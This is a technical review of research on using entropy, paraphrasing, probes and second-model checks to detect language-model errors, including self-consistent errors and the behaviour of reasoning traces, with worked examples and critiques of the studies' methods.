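The first term is the average entropy within a wording. $B$ is the extra entropy from differences between wordings. It is never negative, and it is zero only when every wording gives the same distribution. Rewording therefore tends to raise the entropy of both right and wrong answers, and it improves error detection only if it raises the entropy of wrong answers more.

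Suppose a model always gives the same wrong answer to a question and always gives a different wrong answer to its paraphrase. The answers to each wording have zero entropy, so repeatedly sampling either one doesn't reveal the error. The pooled answers have an entropy of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, all of it from $B$. If both wordings lead to the same wrong answer, $B$ is zero, and rewording doesn't reveal the error either.

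Cox and colleagues similarly split embedding variance into variance within wordings and variance between them. They measure sensitivity to wording by the between-wording share of the total. Like Variance of Variations, this share has a noise floor above zero, which they put at $1/n_s$ for $n_s$ samples per wording, or 16.7% for six samples.

They used this measure to compare two versions of Llama 2 7B. The base version was trained only to predict text, and the chat version was trained further, partly on human ratings, to act as an assistant. Each version answered every question 12 times. The table shows the AUROC of embedding variance.

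| Dataset and model | 12 samples of one wording | 2 samples of each of six wordings |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, base | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| TriviaQA, chat | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Natural Questions, base | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Natural Questions, chat | 0.681 | 0.731 |

Rewording the question barely helped with the base model but raised the chat model's AUROC by four or five points. The researchers conclude that the base model's uncertainty about one wording is already a good guide to its uncertainty about the question, and that later training may have made the chat model's answers depend too much on the exact phrasing.

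The between-wording shares seem to support this, but they are weaker evidence. With two wordings and six samples of each, the share on TriviaQA was 38.0% for the chat model and 34.0% for the base model. The formula adds a small constant to the numerator and twice that constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all the answers agree. A question with 12 identical answers therefore scores 50%, even though rewording didn't change its answers. If the researchers averaged the scores question by question, as the definition suggests, being unanimous more often would by itself make a model look more sensitive to wording.

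With six wordings and two samples of each, the baseline is also 50%, so unanimous questions no longer push the score above it. The gap between the two models then shrinks to about one point, with 53.5% for chat and 52.8% for base on TriviaQA. The improvement in AUROC is better evidence that chat training made the model more sensitive to wording.

### Yes-or-no questions about X-rays

Entropy can also predict which answers will change when the question is reworded. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, tested this with MedGemma-4B, a medical model they fine-tuned to answer yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They calculated entropy from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in a single run. Because each answer is one token, token entropy and answer entropy are the same here.

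The PadChest dataset has 861 questions with about five paraphrases each. At least one paraphrase flipped the answer on 13.2% of these questions. Higher entropy distinguished the flipped questions from the stable ones with an AUROC of 0.823 on PadChest and 0.821 on a second dataset. Entropy also detected wrong answers on PadChest with an AUROC of 0.862.

The link between entropy and flips is partly built in, as the researchers acknowledge. With only two possible answers, entropy is highest when the model is close to 50-50, where even a small effect from rewording can change the answer. The experiment measures the link's strength for these models, but the result may not carry over to free-text answers, where a model can switch between many alternatives.

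On PadChest, withholding the most uncertain fifth of the answers cut the error rate from 8.6% for all answers to 3.3% for those that remained. This caught more than two-thirds of the model's roughly 74 errors, but about 23 were still among its more confident answers.

A model can have a high AUROC for predicting flips and still be useless to a radiologist. In the same study, an untuned version of another model, LLaVA-RAD, reached 0.95. It answered "yes" 89.6% of the time, so its answers rarely changed, and the few that did were easy to pick out.

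### Errors that every sample repeats

Entropy has the most trouble with self-consistent errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) identified these in *Too Consistent to Detect* by taking the model's greedy answer and drawing 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They counted a wrong greedy answer as a self-consistent error if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and as an inconsistent error otherwise. Self-consistent errors lie in the bottom left corner of the difficulty map.

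The label depends on the number of samples and the temperature. A wrong answer that the model gives with 90% probability has about a 21% chance of appearing in all 15 samples, so some of these errors are less fixed than they look. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 can raise a wrong token's probability from 73% to 88%, which raises the chance that all 15 samples agree on it from about 1% to 15%.

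The researchers counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models from 2024, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. They used TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

To see how this affects detection, the researchers built two test sets for each of four models. One contained only self-consistent errors and the other only inconsistent ones. The sets had equal numbers of errors, and each came with the same number of right answers. The researchers then tried several detectors, including the average probability of the answer's tokens, asking the model whether its own answer was true, and semantic entropy.

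The fourth detector was a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's hidden states (the internal numbers it computes while processing text) to predict whether an answer is right. Training a probe requires answers already labelled right or wrong. The table gives the range of AUROC over the four models and two datasets.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
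| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Trained probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy detected inconsistent errors better than the other two methods that need no training, but it was no better than guessing on self-consistent errors. That failure follows partly from how the researchers chose the errors. If every wrong answer in a test set has zero entropy, none can have higher entropy than a right answer. A wrong answer can at best tie with a right one, and a tie counts as half a success, so the AUROC is half the share of right answers that also have zero entropy and can't exceed 0.5. For example, if 80% of the right answers have zero entropy, the AUROC is 0.40.

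(Some of the measured values are slightly above 0.5, perhaps because the researchers computed semantic entropy from 10 samples, not the 15 that defined the errors.)

The low score for semantic entropy is what its definition implies, so the more useful finding is how common self-consistent errors are. A detector's overall AUROC is the average of its scores on the two kinds of error, weighted by how many errors of each kind there are. If a detector scores 0.90 on inconsistent errors and 0.45 on self-consistent ones, its overall AUROC is 0.81 when a fifth of the errors are self-consistent and 0.675 when half are. Its overall score can therefore fall as models improve, if a larger share of the remaining errors are self-consistent, even when its score on each kind stays the same.

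The probes' AUROC also fell, by between 0.06 and 0.14, but this fall has no such built-in cause. A probe gets no information about how much the samples vary, and the researchers trained it on equal numbers of each kind of error. The scores may have fallen because probes partly pick up the model's uncertainty, and this signal is weak when the model repeats the same wrong answer every time.

### Checking with a second model

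Tan and colleagues' remedy is to get a second opinion. They run the question and the first model's answer through another model, without asking it to write anything, and train a second probe on that model's hidden states. The final score combines the two probes:

$$s = (1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{own}} + \lambda\,s_{\text{other}}$$

The researchers chose the weight $\lambda$ that worked best on a separate set of questions. Adding the second model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors by 1.5 to 8.2 points, to between 0.81 and 0.93.

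They expected this to work because different models rarely share self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The Llama model is five times as large and presumably answered many of these questions correctly, so the low figure doesn't mean that the two models' errors are independent.

Results with different second models support this reading. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B to the science questions, the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter model raised it to between 0.836 and 0.845. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the AUROC was 0.869, and the best weight was $\lambda = 1$, which leaves out the first model's hidden states. Much of the benefit of a large second model may simply come from its greater knowledge, which is less help to someone who already uses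 the strongest model available.

In any study of self-consistent errors, some of the apparent errors may come from mistakes in the dataset's answer key. If the key is wrong, a model that knows the right answer will give it every time, and the researchers will count it as a self-consistent error. Faulty keys should therefore be more common among these errors than among errors in general. But a strong second model would often give the same "wrong" answer to such a question, so the overlap of 9.6% suggests that faulty keys explain only a small part of the total.

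A second model is less useful when many models make the same mistake, as they did on Lin and colleagues' multiple-choice finance questions. Tan and colleagues used free-text answers, so their questions had no plausible wrong options to lead different models to the same mistake.

### Confident errors about things the model knows

A model may repeat a wrong answer because it has never learned the right one, but it can also be confidently wrong about something it knows. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, sort errors along two axes, one for whether the model knows the answer and the other for how certain it is. This gives four kinds of error:

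| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the answer | Confident error despite knowledge | Hesitant error despite knowledge |
| Model doesn't know the answer | Confident error from ignorance | Hesitant error from ignorance |

To test whether the model knew an answer, the researchers asked each question in a plain format and took one greedy answer and five samples at a temperature of 0.5. They counted the model as knowing the answer if all six were right and as not knowing it if all six were wrong. On TriviaQA, Llama 3.1-8B got all six right on 66.0% of questions and all six wrong on 30.6%. The researchers set aside the few questions with mixed results.

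They then asked the known questions again, unchanged except for an added introduction. Some introductions were ordinary requests for help, and others were instructions to be accurate. Across three base models, adding an introduction led to wrong answers on 4% to 14% of the known questions. For instance, Mistral-7B correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean when asked plainly, but put it in the Pacific after an instruction to keep its replies "entirely grounded in facts and precision".

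The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first token, the gap between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer still counted as certain, depending on the model, dataset and measure. With semantic entropy, the figure for instruction-tuned Mistral was 22.8% on TriviaQA and 31.2% on Natural Questions. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, had found a similar range of 10% to 40% with two other introductions.

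This range covers only errors on questions that the model had just answered correctly six times, not all errors or all answers. Base Mistral, for example, went wrong on about 9% of such questions in Natural Questions, and semantic entropy classed 20% of those errors as certain, which is roughly 2% of the questions. That rate may still be serious in medicine or law, where neither the model's record on the question nor its confidence would give any warning.

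To validate their knowledge test, the researchers tried steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's hidden states to push it towards true answers. Steering adds no facts, so it should work only if the model already has the knowledge. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13–21% of errors on known questions and 5–7% of errors on unknown ones. The test does separate two groups, though the model could evidently produce some of the answers classed as "unknown".

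Further training seems to make a model's certainty less informative, which fits Cox and colleagues' comparison of base and chat models. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had one of at least 0.9.

### Common misconceptions

Questions that invite a popular false belief are another hard case, because a model may have seen the false answer in training more often than the true one. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on TruthfulQA, which consists of such questions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 for Qwen2-7B and 0.55 to 0.60 across four models. Trained probes reached 0.80 to 0.94 on the same models.

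The researchers tested whether the models' hidden states could distinguish right answers from wrong ones, using answers from the dataset rather than the models' own. This favours the probes, because a probe takes in both the question and the supplied answer, whereas an entropy calculated from the question alone would be the same for both answers. The figure of 0.58 is therefore weaker evidence about a model's own mistakes than Tan and colleagues' results are.

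The advantage of probes also seems to be specific to misconceptions. On three ordinary datasets, asking Qwen2-7B whether an answer was true gave an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.95, about the same as a classifier that used its hidden states. In the same comparison, asking that question on TruthfulQA gave 0.48.

Probes may not work on new kinds of question, which is a serious weakness. When Cho and colleagues trained a probe only on TruthfulQA and tested it on the three ordinary datasets, its average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. Training on several datasets raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the instruction-tuned models. Entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training.

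Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, argue that scores like entropy detect consistency, not correctness. They gave 16 models multiple-choice questions in several prompt formats. Average entropy differed clearly between questions on which a model's choice was stable and those on which it was unstable in all three datasets that the paper concentrates on. It differed clearly between right and wrong answers in Wiki-FACTOR, but not in TruthfulQA or the medical dataset Med-HALT.

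This result fits the others, but the test only compares averages. It can show that two groups differ, but not how well entropy would sort individual answers.

### Do self-consistent errors change when the question is reworded?

The value of rewording as an error detector depends heavily on this question. If a model gives the same wrong answer to every sample of one wording, a paraphrase could have three results:

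| Answers to the paraphrase | Does rewording reveal the error? | Does it suggest the right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The same wrong answer | No | No |
| Other wrong answers | Yes | No |
| The right answer | Yes | Yes |

Using paraphrases in this way goes back at least to *SAC3* (2023). The method asks a language model for several questions with the same meaning as the original, then uses a second prompt to compare each one with the original and discards any that don't match. It then checks whether the answers to the remaining questions agree with the original answer. The method was designed to catch errors that repeated sampling misses. It will fail whenever the top row of the table applies.

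Researchers still use *SAC3* as a baseline, but sometimes with fewer rewordings. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) tested it with only two to save computing time. If each rewording had an independent 30% chance of changing a wrong answer, two would reveal the error 51% of the time and ten would reveal it 97% of the time, so testing with two could make the method look much weaker than it is.

No published experiment seems to start with self-consistent errors and count how many change when the question is reworded. Several studies come close, but each leaves out something important.

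The closest study is *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026). It took TriviaQA and SimpleQA questions that Llama 3.1-8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly and asked each one again using paraphrases, different instructions and different sampling settings. The models gave the right answer at least once on 62% of these questions. On 36% they never gave the right answer or expressed uncertainty, and on the remaining 2% they expressed uncertainty at least once but were never right. The researchers also checked that the paraphrases didn't hint at the right answer.

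Kim and colleagues' 62% covers every kind of initial error, many of which may have been uncertain guesses, so it doesn't measure the share of self-consistent errors that rewording fixes. The recoveries were also fragile. Gemma answered the typical recovered question correctly on only 17% of its paraphrases, and Llama on 13%. As with GPT-3.5's recoveries on GSM8K, repeated attempts at the original wording might have worked just as well.

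The 36% isn't a count of self-consistent errors either, because an error is included whether the model gives ten different wrong answers to ten wordings or repeats the same one. The detection results suggest the group is mixed. Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed 34.2% of the errors that never recovered and 35.6% of those that did. If most of the unrecovered errors had been confident repetitions of one answer, the detectors should have missed many more of them.

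In a second version, the researchers told the models they could say "I don't know". The share of errors where the models never gave a right answer or showed any uncertainty then fell from 36% to 4%, and the detectors missed 50.4% of the few that remained. A single admission of doubt under any condition was enough to remove a question from this group, so the fall doesn't mean that the models usually admitted when they didn't know. But inviting doubt may reveal some persistent errors that rewording alone would not.

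Ganesh and colleagues look at whether a wrong answer stays the same across versions of the prompt, not only whether it becomes right. They call an error persistent if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt give the same choice at least 80% of the time. Most errors on TruthfulQA were persistent, while errors on Med-HALT were much more random.

The difference may come partly from how the study varied the prompts. For TruthfulQA it changed only the order of the worked examples before the question, but for Med-HALT it shuffled the answer options, which could disturb a model much more. Of the three main datasets, it paraphrased the text only in Wiki-FACTOR, where the errors were a mixture of both kinds, and it didn't check that the paraphrases kept the meaning. Each model also gave one fixed choice per prompt, so the results can't show which errors would be self-consistent under repeated sampling.

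An older study offers inconclusive evidence for the same conclusion. *Can Large Language Models Provide Security & Privacy Advice?* (2023) tested Bard and ChatGPT on 122 misconceptions, each worded several ways. Each model gave the same kind of verdict across all wordings for about 55% of the misconceptions, but that figure includes correct verdicts as well as wrong ones.

*HACK* shows that some confident errors depend on the prompt. To find confident errors despite knowledge, the researchers selected questions that the model had answered correctly in a plain format, so every such error goes away when the question returns to that format. Because of this selection, the study can't show how common these errors are among confident errors in general.

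The overlap in confident errors between framings hints at how firmly those errors persist. For each pair of framings, Simhi and colleagues divided the number of confident errors common to both by the number found in either. On Natural Questions, with certainty measured by semantic entropy, this ratio averaged between 13% and 27%, depending on the model, compared with 4% to 10% for random groups of errors of the same size. If the two framings produce equal numbers of confident errors, a ratio of 13% to 27% means that about 23% to 42% of the confident errors in one framing are also confident errors in the other. The rest aren't all corrections, because they include questions that the model got wrong again with less certainty.

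A fairly simple direct test would start with questions on which all 15 samples give the same wrong answer. People would check that the answer key is correct and that each paraphrase keeps the question's meaning. Researchers would then draw 15 samples for each paraphrase and report how often the model repeated its mistake, made a different one or got the answer right.

As with the arrows on the difficulty map, the test would also need a second batch of answers to the original wording, to show how many change by chance.

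## Studies of reasoning traces and the limits of entropy

Most of the error-detection tests used questions with short answers. A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers, and this changes where its uncertainty appears.

### Certain of the answer, unsure of the route

When a model answers a multiple-choice question directly, its uncertainty shows in the probabilities of A, B, C and D. A model that reasons first has usually settled on a letter by the time it writes one, so that letter has a probability close to 100%. In another run, the model may reason differently and give a different letter an equally high probability.

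Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a Qwen model to reason about HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They tested the average probability of the tokens in its final answer as a confidence score. The model was right 63% of the time and the score's expected calibration error was 0.36, which suggests an average confidence of about 99%. The score still had an AUROC of 0.72, so the small differences near 100% helped somewhat to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

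The identity for pooling answers from several wordings also works for chains of reasoning. If $c$ is a complete chain and $A$ is the final answer, then

$$H(A) = \mathbb{E}_c\big[H(A \mid c)\big] + B$$

The first term is the uncertainty that remains once the chain is written, and $B$ is the entropy that comes from different chains leading to different answers. With long reasoning, the first term is often close to zero and nearly all the entropy is in $B$. We can't measure $B$ from a single run, even if we know the exact probability of its final answer.

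In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) gives an example of the gap between token and answer entropy. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters chose D on a multiple-choice question whose correct answer was B, with a reported token entropy of 0.000 bits. Five samples then gave D, A, B, D and C, for an answer entropy of 1.922 bits (1.33 nats).

The example is puzzling because these small models answer briefly, without a chain of reasoning. If every token really had zero entropy, all five runs would have given the same letter. The two measurements can't describe the same sampling process, so the gap may come partly from how the study measured token entropy.

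The same five answers make sense if we imagine a model that reasons first. Suppose its response is 400 tokens long and only one token, near the start, is in doubt. That token decides which of four approaches the model takes, and each approach always leads to its own letter. If the approach that leads to D has a probability of 40% and the others have 20% each, the entropies are:

| What we measure | Entropy in nats |
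|---|---|
| The token that picks the approach | 1.33 |
| The final letter, given the reasoning | 0 |
| Average over all 400 tokens | 0.003 |
| Final answers over many runs | 1.33 |

Answer entropy can't exceed the total token entropy of a response, averaged over many runs, because answers can differ only if their tokens differ. But in a long response, that total can be large even when the average entropy per token is near zero, so the answers can still vary widely.

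Errors don't always come with high answer entropy either. Mudgal used answer entropy to decide when to pass a question to a larger model, which worked for some pairs of models but failed for Gemma3-1B. That model was right on only 40% to 65% of the questions, depending on the dataset, but it gave nearly the same answer every time, so its entropy was almost no help in deciding which questions to pass on.

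### Falling entropy is not the same as progress

In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez i Català, Montañez and colleagues ask when a fall in answer entropy during reasoning indicates progress towards the correct answer. If we stop a trace (the reasoning written in one run) after $k$ steps, let the model finish it many times and count the answers, we get an answer entropy $H_k$ and a probability $P_k$ of the correct answer.

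Before the first step, these numbers are the question's ordinary answer entropy and solve rate, so we can draw a trace as a path on the difficulty map that starts at the question's dot. The path usually ends near the top left corner if the answer is right and near the bottom left corner if it is wrong.

The paper proves that a fall in entropy need not make the correct answer more probable. In its counterexample, two possible answers each start with a probability of 50%. The model's first step is equally likely to raise the correct answer's probability to 90% or lower it to 10%. Entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 nats in both cases. The researchers measure the gain from a step as $\ln(P_k/P_{k-1})$, where $P_k$ is the correct answer's probability after step $k$. The gain is 0.59 when the probability rises and −1.61 when it falls, so the average gain is −0.51.

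The average probability of the correct answer stays the same in this example, since 90% and 10% average to 50%. The same holds for any model that samples its own reasoning, because $P_{k-1}$ already averages over every way the trace might continue. True answer entropy, however, falls or stays level on average, because each step can only add information about how the trace will end. This is true even of a model that is always wrong, so a decline in entropy is not by itself evidence of good reasoning.

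The condition that would make falling entropy meaningful is the stepwise informativeness assumption itself. Among steps that reduce entropy, the average gain must be positive:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} \;\middle|\; H_k < H_{k-1}\right] \ge \varepsilon_k > 0$$

The average gain over all steps can't be positive, because the logarithm gives losses more weight than equal gains. The condition can therefore hold only if harmful steps tend not to reduce entropy. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 80% and there is one alternative. The next step raises that probability to 95% two times in three and lowers it to 50% otherwise. Entropy falls from 0.50 to 0.20 nats after the good step and rises to 0.69 after the bad one, so in this case a fall in entropy identifies the good step.

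The opposite happens on a stuck question. A partial correction raises entropy, as it did for the question about cyclic groups, while a step that removes the last chance of a right answer reduces it to zero. The condition is an average over questions, so it can hold for a whole benchmark and still fail on the questions where a model is overconfident.

Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues argue that training determines whether the condition holds. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, so its reasoning may become informative about the answer it will give but not about the right answer. Fine-tuning on correct worked solutions links the two, and rewarding correct answers should strengthen the link. They don't prove that any kind of training produces the condition.

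### The test on sixteen models

Testing the condition directly would take too much computation, so the researchers measured a simpler quantity, the alignment coefficient. They took one trace per question, stopped it at regular intervals and had the model finish it 16 times from each stopping point. The coefficient is the correlation between answer entropy and $-\ln P_k$, the surprisal of the correct answer, across a trace's stopping points. It is positive if entropy tends to fall as the correct answer becomes more probable, and negative if entropy tends to fall as the correct answer becomes less probable.

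The test covered sixteen models and four datasets: GSM8K and SVAMP (both arithmetic word problems), the ARC science questions, and algebra problems from MATH. Six of the models came in both a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions. The table shows the average coefficients for four of these pairs.

| Model | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, tuned | MATH, base | MATH, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
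| Gemma-2-2B | −0.53 | 0.52 | −0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.32 | 0.76 | −0.39 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.68 | 0.74 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.73 |

The tuned version had the higher coefficient in 23 of 24 comparisons across six pairs and four datasets. But the Qwen base models already had strongly positive coefficients on GSM8K, so weak alignment isn't a general feature of base models. The paper also describes alignment as strongest in models optimised for reasoning, but its results don't support this. The tuned Qwen2.5-14B had a higher coefficient than DeepSeek-R1-Distilled, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, on every dataset.

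DeepSeek-R1-Distilled had the most extreme contrast, with 0.795 on GSM8K and −0.775 on MATH. The researchers attribute low values on MATH to problems that exceed a model's abilities, but this explanation fits the small base models better than DeepSeek-R1-Distilled. In *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, Gwak, Son and Kim (2025) found that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 solved 40% of the problems in AIME 2025, a competition much harder than MATH.

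The length limit may instead explain the negative coefficient. The researchers stopped generation after 600 tokens, though reasoning models often write much more on a competition problem, and they put all responses without a readable answer into one category. If nearly all the early continuations are cut off before giving an answer, most fall into this category and entropy is low. Once later continuations start reaching the correct answer, entropy rises along with the probability of the correct answer, which makes the coefficient negative.

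Accuracy also affects the coefficient, which tends to be positive for traces that end in a confident right answer and negative for those that end in a confident wrong one. In the 50–50 counterexample, half the traces would score 1 and half −1, for an average of zero. A model that solves more problems will therefore tend to have a higher average, even if its wrong traces look no more uncertain. Comparing models at equal solve rates would help separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of uncertainty in wrong traces.

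The same problem applies to an experiment in which the researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemma-2-2B on worked GSM8K solutions. The model's coefficient rose from negative to positive during training. This is good evidence that training caused the change, but the training was also meant to make the model better at GSM8K.

In a separate check on 100 GSM8K problems, they shuffled the tokens in each partial trace before asking the model to continue. The coefficient for DeepSeek-R1-Distilled dropped from 0.795 to 0.020, and those for three other models dropped to around zero or below. The link between entropy and correctness therefore depends on the content of the reasoning, not just its length.

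All these coefficients measure steps within one trace, not changes between a question and its paraphrase, so their values don't apply to arrows on the difficulty map. The general warning still applies, because a paraphrase can also lower entropy by making a wrong answer more dominant. How often that happens has to be measured for each model and dataset. A better wording can also raise a model's average solve rate on a question, while the model's own reasoning steps leave that average fixed because it already includes them.

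### Signs of trouble inside a trace

Token entropy can rise or fall on average, so its pattern could be more useful for finding where reasoning goes wrong. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's traces on problems from the AMC and AIME maths competitions and divided them into short segments. Gemini 3 Pro judged whether each segment was valid, and people checked its judgements.

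Token entropy spiked on average at the segment where the reasoning first went wrong, and invalid segments had higher entropy than valid ones. The researchers also restarted failed traces from the last valid segment. In more than 20% of cases, at least one new continuation reached the right answer, so in those cases the model had failed because of the steps it took, not because it completely lacked the ability to solve the problem. It would help to know how often the same number of fresh attempts from the beginning would have succeeded.

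More than 85% of the errors began in the first 30% of the trace. Wrong traces continue for a long time after the error, so this percentage reflects both how early models go wrong and how much they write afterwards. An error at the tenth segment would be halfway through a 20-segment solution, but only a fifth of the way through if the model wrote another 40 segments after it.

In *ERR+*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared whole traces on AIME 2024 and found that token entropy dropped more sharply in correct traces than in wrong ones. They then added a training bonus for traces with large drops, but only when the final answer was right, because entropy can also drop after an invalid step.

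Gwak and colleagues found a similar pattern on AIME 2025. Average entropy fluctuated at first and then decayed towards zero in correct traces, but stayed flat with occasional spikes in wrong ones. They tested whether they could use this pattern to pick the best of five traces for each problem, choosing either the trace with the lowest entropy or the one with the fewest abrupt jumps in entropy between steps.

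| Model | Average accuracy of a trace | Lowest entropy | Fewest jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 40% | 48% | 53% |
| R1-distilled Llama-8B | 33% | 34% | 39% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67% | 60% | 69% |

Choosing the trace with the lowest entropy helped the first model but did worse than a random choice for Qwen3-8B. Choosing the smoothest trace helped all three models, though Qwen3-8B's gain of two points amounts to less than one of the 30 problems in AIME 2025. Another score, based on how far the model's token probabilities were from uniform, did better than smoothness for two smaller Qwen3 models, at 45% against 41% and 73% against 69%.

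The pattern also isn't universal. *InfoDensity* (2026) tested five models on four sets of maths problems and found that the change in entropy at one step was too noisy to show whether that step was correct. Entropy fell more sharply overall in correct traces, but in three of the five models it also fell in wrong ones.

### A steady fall in answer entropy

Zhao (2026), in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, measured answer entropy instead of token entropy. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote one solution to each problem, then completed the solution five times from the end of every step. Zhao called a trace monotone if its answer entropy never rose by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next.

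On the full GSM8K test set, 93.2% of monotone traces were right, compared with 81.7% of the others. The gap was larger on MATH-500, at 63.7% against 30.4%. Traces with more rises were less accurate. On MATH-500, 43.4% of traces with one rise were right, compared with 24.2% of those with two.

The total fall in entropy from the first step to the last did not correlate significantly with correctness in a pilot test on 300 GSM8K problems. Zhao concludes that the shape of entropy's path matters more than the size of the drop. Easy questions could explain much of this. If the five answers agree from the start and never change, the trace counts as monotone with a total drop of zero, and its answer is probably right. Entropy has further to fall when the answers start out scattered, but those questions are also harder.

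In the pilot, Zhao tried to account for problem difficulty, partly by including how well three separate solutions to the same problem agreed. Monotone traces still had about 2.4 times the odds of being right compared with non-monotone ones. This suggests that steadiness helps predict correctness beyond what difficulty explains, although three solutions give only a rough measure of difficulty.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the pilot's figures. First, its overall accuracy was 63.0%, while the full GSM8K figures imply about 89.5%. A random sample of 300 problems wouldn't differ that much by chance, so the pilot and the full run must have used different conditions. Second, three more runs of the pilot with different random seeds gave an average gap of 9.1 points between monotone and other traces, well below the original 21.9.

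Even in the pilot, 31.2% of monotone traces were wrong. When Zhao kept only the most promising 73.7% of problems, selecting them by monotonicity gave 68.8% accuracy and used about 1,500 tokens per problem. Selecting them by voting, meaning agreement among three full solutions, gave 70.6% and used about 830 tokens. The path shows where a solution became uncertain, which voting doesn't, but anyone who only wants to know which answers to trust may be better off sampling a few more.

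### Short and long reasoning

Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to notice a mistake, and it could also make the model less confident in a poor answer. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* with two tasks that have many correct answers. In one, the model had to list every course timetable without conflicts, and in the other, every subset of a given set of numbers that adds up to a target. The researchers used algorithms to find all the solutions, then asked each model to state its confidence from 0 to 100 and compared that with its recall, the share of solutions it had found.

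They compared three short-reasoning models with three long-reasoning ones. On the timetabling task, the calibration error was above 78% for all the short-reasoning models. It was at least 18 points lower with long reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini had an error below 10%, but the open long-reasoning models were still above 56%. As the problems grew harder, the long-reasoning models reported less confidence, while the short-reasoning ones remained confident even though they found a smaller share of the solutions.

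Only the Qwen pair used one model with its reasoning mode switched on and off. The GPT comparison, for example, used gpt-4o-mini and o4-mini, which differ in much more than reasoning length, so the result is better evidence about two kinds of model than about length alone. Within the long-reasoning models, however, more rounds of reflection raised recall and lowered confidence, which suggests that the reasoning itself helps.

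Comparing confidence with recall can also exaggerate overconfidence. On the subset task, 86% of the solutions that Qwen3-8B listed in reasoning mode were correct, but it found only 21% of all solutions. If the model's confidence referred to whether the listed solutions were correct, a confidence of 86% would be perfectly calibrated but would look 65 points too high when compared with recall.

Changing the temperature had little effect on recall or calibration. Combining the solutions from 32 runs helped much more, raising Qwen3-8B's recall on the timetabling task from 10% to 50% and reducing its calibration error from 77% to 64%. Different runs had found different solutions, so the model was confident in each run's list even though it lacked solutions found in other runs.

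These tasks have no single correct answer, so the results don't show that long reasoning reduces overconfident errors on ordinary questions. Faghih and colleagues found that reasoning mode made some models' verdicts less stable on reworded factual questions from SimpleQA.

### Training on checkable answers

Developers train many reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check. The model attempts a problem several times, and training makes the attempts that reached the right answer more likely. A wrong answer gets no reward, whether the model was unsure of it or confident in it.

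This training narrows the distribution of answers. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 responses to each maths problem from several models before and after training. Answer entropy fell in every comparison, but average token entropy sometimes rose.

| Model after training | Accuracy | Answer entropy | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5 billion parameters | 54.5% → 65.4% | 1.30 → 0.66 | 0.44 → 0.52 |
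| DAPO, 32 billion parameters | 43.0% → 61.3% | 1.61 → 0.61 | 0.18 → 0.29 |

After training, both models were less certain about their next word but gave less varied final answers, which is possible if more of their different lines of reasoning reach the same answer. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that training mostly changes tokens the model was already uncertain about. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the highest-entropy positions before and after training overlapped by more than 86%, and the tokens with the highest initial entropy tended to gain the most.

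Some of the fall in answer entropy is desirable, since a model that becomes more accurate gives the right answer more often. The fall is worrying when the model still gets the question wrong. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) examined 256 responses per question from two small Qwen models and found that answer entropy fell at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the model had almost never solved before training.

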